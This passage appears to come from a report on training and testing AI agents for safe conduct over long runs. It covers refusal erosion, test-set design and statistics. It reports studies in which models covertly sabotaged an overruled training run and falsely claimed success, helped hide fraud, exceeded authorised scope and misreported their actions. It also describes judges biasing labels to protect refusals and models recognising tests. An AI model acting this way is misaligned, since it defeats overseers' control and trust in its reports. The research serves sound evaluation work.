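Repeated requests from the user have a similar effect. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often an agent refuses a harmful request and then carries it out later in the same run. Claude Opus 4.6 first refused in 76% of the adversarial runs and later complied in 8% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in 47% of the runs it had first refused, and Mistral Large 3 in 60%. Much of the agent training described earlier ends the run at the refusal, so the model never practises refusing again. A trainer could continue some of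 those runs and have the user ask again after ten harmless tasks.

Long runs can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that fell apart and seldom recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link with the context window filling up, so a larger window or a better summary might not reduce them.

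### What to put in the training runs

| Choice | Problem it addresses | Evidence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Train on contexts full of bad examples | Copying earlier behaviour | Tested on one chat model, up to lengths seen in training |
| Restate rules after each summary | Lost rules | Tested as a change to the software, without training |
| Train memory for instructions | Fading rules | OpenAI reports success, without method or figures |
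| Include compaction in training runs | Poor summaries | Proposed; the published methods target task success |
| Long harmless prefixes | Fading rules, distraction | Used in tests; proposed for training agents |
| Hazards that arrive late | Care only at the start | Proposed for training |
| A length curriculum | Too little signal from long runs | Proposed |

Adding a long harmless prefix takes the least effort of the untested choices. The trainer puts a record of ordinary work in front of an existing short example and trains only on the final reply. Some of these examples must end in a harmless request that the agent carries out, or the model could learn to treat length itself as a warning sign. The type of filler also matters, since GPT-4.1-nano performed better in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests with ordinary prose than with random tokens or a list of other tasks. Records of the agent's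 own work would be closer to real use than any of these.

Late hazards take more work to build because the danger has to arise from the task. An owner might withdraw an approval at step 150, or a folder might lose its backup halfway through the job. Shen's release workflows already change the rules partway through, but Shen used them for testing. In training, the hazard should arrive at different points and sometimes not at all, so that the agent can't learn to be careful only at certain steps.

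A length curriculum starts with short runs and lengthens them as the agent improves. This would reduce the number of GRPO groups in which every run fails. If each step carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, every run would contain a violation in about 95% of groups of eight 500-step runs. If training first on 20-step runs cut the risk to 0.1% per step, about 39% of the 500-step runs would contain a violation, and nearly every group would have runs with and without violations to compare.

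Training on runs as long as those the agent will face may still not be enough, since SaFeR-Steer's protection weakened in longer conversations despite training on dialogues of similar length. It is also impractical to train mainly on runs that last for days. A trainer could instead save the state of a long run near its end and start many short attempts from there, much as Dai and colleagues trained from recorded states in far shorter attacks. The agent would then practise with a crowded context, several old summaries and a rule it read hundreds of steps ago, without repeating those steps for every attempt.

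## Testing whether the training holds on unseen long runs

Suppose a developer has trained an agent to respect limits on file-management tasks of up to 40 steps, and wants to know whether to trust it with 1,000-step jobs that use other tools. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench and WebArena measure what agents can do but don't by themselves measure alignment over long runs. The developer therefore needs a separate test, and has to set aside material for it before training starts so that the agent doesn't see it during training.

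### Changing one thing at a time

The developer keeps whole attack types, tools, task families and run lengths out of training, then builds one test set for each. Every set needs both attacks and legitimate tasks. For the file-management agent, the sets might look like this:

| Test set | Attack | Tools | Legitimate tasks | Step at which the hazard arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Request split over turns | Files, terminal | Limits on requests and storage | 20 |
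| New attack | Instruction planted in a file | Files, terminal | Limits on requests and storage | 20 |
| New tools | Request split over turns | Database, calendar | Limits on requests and storage | 20 |
| New task family | Request split over turns | Files, terminal | Approvals that can lapse | 20 |
| Longer runs | Request split over turns | Files, terminal | Limits on requests and storage | 400 |
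| Everything new | Instruction planted in a record | Database, calendar | Approvals that can lapse | 400 |

If violations rose from 2% on the first set to 40% on the last, the developer would need the results from the middle sets to see what to fix. Dai and colleagues made the change in the third row by training on file-system tasks and testing on eight other tools and websites.

The last set is still necessary because changes can interact. Suppose the violation rate is 2% on the familiar set, 5% with new tools and 8% on longer runs. If the effects added up, the rate for new tools on longer runs would be 11%. A measured rate of 40% would suggest a failure that neither change causes alone. For example, the agent might look up the rules for an unfamiliar tool early in the run and lose them when the software summarises its history.

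A longer run fills more of the agent's context and gives it more chances to go wrong, and these two effects need separate tests. The developer can measure the effect of a fuller context by putting more ordinary work before a single hazard, and the effect of more chances to go wrong by adding more hazards.

All training settings, including the size of any penalty and when training stops, must be final before anyone looks at these results. Once a developer adjusts the training in response to a test set, that set is no longer unseen and the developer needs a new one.

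### The models to compare

A low violation rate may have little to do with the training under test, so the developer should run the same tasks on the untrained model, on the untrained model with a safety prompt, and on a model given single-turn safety training. The single-turn training should use the same harmful goals, the same harmless data, and the same number of updates and trained words as the training under test. Otherwise a gain might come from more data or a wider range of subjects.

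Suppose the untrained model breaks a rule in 30% of longer runs. A safety prompt lowers the rate to 18%, single-turn training to 15%, and training on whole runs to 12%. The developer could truthfully report that training on whole runs reduced the rate by 60%, but only 3 of the 18 percentage points come from training on whole runs instead of single turns. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 15% and 12%, the developer needs about 2,000 independent runs of each model. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce that number.

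Those runs would compare two particular models. To support a claim about the training method, researchers would also need to train several models from different random seeds, because one of the two may have turned out unusually well by chance.

### What to record

For attacks, the test should record how much harm the agent did and whether it refused before doing any. For example, in 100 attacks that aim to delete a directory, an agent might refuse before deleting anything in 55, refuse after deleting some files in 10, delete everything in 20 and crash in 15. It would have refused in 65% of the runs, but before doing any harm in only 55%. The attacks would have fully succeeded in 20% of the runs and done at least some harm in 30%. Crashes should be counted separately, since a more capable agent might have finished the deletion.

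Three other measures apply to legitimate tasks. In 100 such runs, the agent might finish without a violation in 70, finish after breaking a rule in 12, break a rule and then fail in 8, and give up in 10 although a permitted way to finish was available. The safe completion rate is then 70%, the overall violation rate 20% and the over-refusal rate 10%. As in Shen's tests, the check for violations has to cover the whole history.

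The test should also record the step at which each run first fails. Without this record, a developer can't tell an agent that occasionally breaks rules throughout a run from one that follows them for 300 steps and then stops following them.

### Small risks over many steps

If every step carries the same independent risk $p$ of a violation, the chance of at least one in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

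With $p$ at 0.1%, this is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

In practice, the risk is seldom independent from step to step, partly because some tasks are more dangerous than others. If one task in ten carries a 1% risk at each step and the rest carry none, the average is still 0.1%, but only 10% of 1,000-step runs would contain a violation, because the safe tasks stay safe at any length. The estimate can also be too low. If the risk is 0.1% per step for the first 100 steps and 0.5% afterwards, perhaps because the rules have faded from the agent's context, 99% of 1,000-step runs would contain a violation.

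Violations also cluster. Ten violations in 100 runs of 100 steps is a rate of 0.1% per step. If all ten occur in the same run, 1% of runs contain a violation, not the 10% that the formula predicts.

The developer should therefore measure how the risk changes during a run instead of assuming that it stays constant. At each step, or each block of steps, the calculation uses only the runs that are still going and have had no violation so far. If $n_t$ runs meet that description and $d_t$ of them have their first violation in block $t$, then

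$$h_t = \frac{d_t}{n_t}, \qquad \text{share still clean after block } k = \prod_{t=1}^{k}(1-h_t).$$

Suppose 200 test runs reach step 300 without a failure, and 4 of them (2%) fail in the next 100 steps. Of the 100 runs that reach step 800 without a failure, 9 (9%) fail in the next 100 steps. This rise suggests that the agent becomes less careful as a run goes on. But tasks that take 800 steps could also be riskier from the start, so the developer should make the same comparison within each kind of task. If no test run went past step 900, the developer has no data on the failure rate at step 1,000.

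### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures doesn't establish that the risk is zero. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If all 48 runs are clean, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 6.05%, so an agent that breaks a rule in about one run in 17 could still pass. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 clean runs. Getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995, or about three million steps if each run has 1,000 steps.

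The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. Shen's penalised agent made no profitable violation in 48 restricted attempts, but those were two attempts at each of 24 tasks. If the second attempt always had the same outcome as the first, the test would really contain 24 observations, and the limit would be 11.7%. For cases in between, a common approximation is

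$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With two attempts and a correlation of 0.5, 48 attempts count as 32, and the limit is 8.9%. New tasks therefore add more information than new attempts at old ones. Even then, the limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample, at the lengths the developer tested.

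### Anthropic's search for new failures

A fixed test set contains only the dangers its builders thought of. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for others in the Anthropic study *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI agent audits another by playing the people around it in a simulated workplace. They devised deployments where a failure would plausibly do harm, ran current models through them and read the transcripts. When they found a clear failure, they typically ran that scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes.

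In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI laboratory. The team planned a training run to remove a model's internal representations of its own states. Gemini objected, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then found that the training job would load a file from a cache without checking it, and put a file of zeros in the cache. The job ran for three hours and changed nothing of substance, and Gemini reported success. It admitted the substitution only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

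A second scenario resembles a multi-turn attack. A founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to send investors notices saying that $180,000 remained, then to answer one investor's question without going into detail, then to delete a line showing a $35,000 transfer to himself. GPT-5.5 did all three. After the notices had gone out, it read a lawyer's instruction not to send them until she had approved the figure, but it kept helping. It refused only the next request, which was to rewrite the board minutes. A test that checked only whether the agent ever refused would count this run as a success.

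The table gives the number of runs out of 20 in which a model failed. The first column includes cases where the model stopped or altered the training run without permission but told the team.

| Model | Interfered with the training run | Tampered with records to hide the fraud | Sent confidential material outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
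| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

Eleven of Gemini's 19 interventions were covert. Among the other eleven models in that scenario, only Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention, and it did so once. With only 20 runs per model, the 95% interval for Gemini's covert rate is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no covert runs could still have a true rate of 16%.

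The table shows why developers should hold out whole task families. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the training run but nearly always helped hide the fraud, and Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. A developer who tested only one of these scenarios would have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

Claude models had also improved greatly on Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, where the model typically acted to save itself. In the new scenarios, Claude models mostly overrode people for reasons they considered ethical. Passing the first kind of test evidently doesn't guarantee restraint in the second. But the study can't show that the earlier safety training failed to transfer, because it didn't include versions of the models without that training, which might have done worse.

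Lynch and colleagues kept scenarios because they produced failures, so the rates don't estimate how often models fail in real use. They also refined the training-run scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so other models may have scored better because nobody had looked for a version they would fail.

The last column leaves out one of the study's main findings. In a scenario about a misleading safety claim, Opus 4.5's emails to outside auditors were blocked. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and drafted a question for her to post to researchers at other companies. Each message looked reasonable by itself, and the team could not reliably score the sequence automatically, so they counted only material that the model sent out itself. Opus 4.5 scored zero on that count, partly because the team had revised the scenario by then.

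### Judges that change the result

The same study found that language-model judges, which many safety tests depend on, can change their labels according to how they are told the labels will be used. The judges read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, and labelled whether it had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. Its error rate was 3.3% when the prompt said that the opposite label would be used that way. The 90 calls covered only 18 transcripts, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

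GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 mislabelled between 1.1% and 14.4% of calls. The transcripts all concerned values that Claude models tend to defend, so other judges may have biases that this experiment didn't test for.

A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Claude Mythos Preview's errors from 85.6% to 6.7%. It also led the model to return no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. A tester should define each outcome precisely, avoid telling the judge what will happen to the labels, and let it decline to give one. Comparing a sample of the judge's labels with human labels would show whether these precautions worked. Where a program can detect the violation, such as exceeding a limit on requests, using the program instead of a model judge avoids the problem.

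### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and the main worry is that it behaves better. In earlier work that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. Its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, so the 0% rate had depended partly on the model recognizing the test.

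Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that do a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about how they will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what a model believes is being tested. For instance, a model that takes an exercise for a test of hacking skill might treat a warning as another obstacle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

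Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show whether it would behave the same way outside a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned being tested in 12 of its 20 runs of the training scenario. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often.

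Pooling different tests can also create a false pattern. For example, in a scenario with little temptation, a model might recognise the test in 60 of 100 runs and deceive in 5% of runs whether or not it recognises the test. In a more tempting scenario, it might recognise the test in 10 of 100 runs and deceive in 40%, again regardless of recognition. When the two scenarios are combined, the deception rate is 10% in runs with recognition and 29% in runs without it. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less in samples where it showed awareness of an alignment test, but differences between scenarios explained the link, so Apollo Research stopped treating it as clear evidence that awareness reduced deception.

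This problem is more likely in long tests, because any simulated tool reply can reveal the simulation. If 0.5% of simulated replies contain an inconsistency that the model would notice, about 10% of 20-step runs contain at least one, and 87% of 400-step runs do. The model might then behave differently on longer runs because it has recognised the simulation, rather than because the runs are longer. Using real tools in a sandbox removes many of these clues.

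OpenAI also starts tests from real conversations, with identifying details removed. For agent tasks, a language model imitates the tools, using a copy of the original files and the recorded tool replies as a guide. A new model can then continue from the same point even if it takes different actions. These tests have realistic long histories, but the imitated replies can still reveal to the new model that it is in a simulation.

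### System cards and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now cover many of these risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, obedience to warnings and restrictions, and conduct in realistic work settings. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from a test the company built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. When faced with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

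Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. The newer model therefore did worse on this test of staying in scope, although it had done better on another. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the institute noted that any awareness of being in a simulation may have affected the results.

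Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. Readers need this information to judge whether a score of 0% reflects transfer or practice on something similar. The revision also acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

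In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain's second reason was that, in some tests, the model didn't accurately tell users what it had done.

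Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that Astra had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but would carry on without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that could be unsafe. A test of task completion alone would have shown only the improvement. The decision to halt the launch was separate from the incident of 20 September, in which an agent got around network restrictions during training. That incident involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

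Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI said it would look for the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

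OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially tests of agents at work. It was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which is similar to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That follows only if recognising tests mainly makes the model look better, and OpenAI's finding on warnings shows that it sometimes makes the model look worse. The scores may also be a poor guide to very long runs, since OpenAI says it is still working to add longer interactions to its tests.
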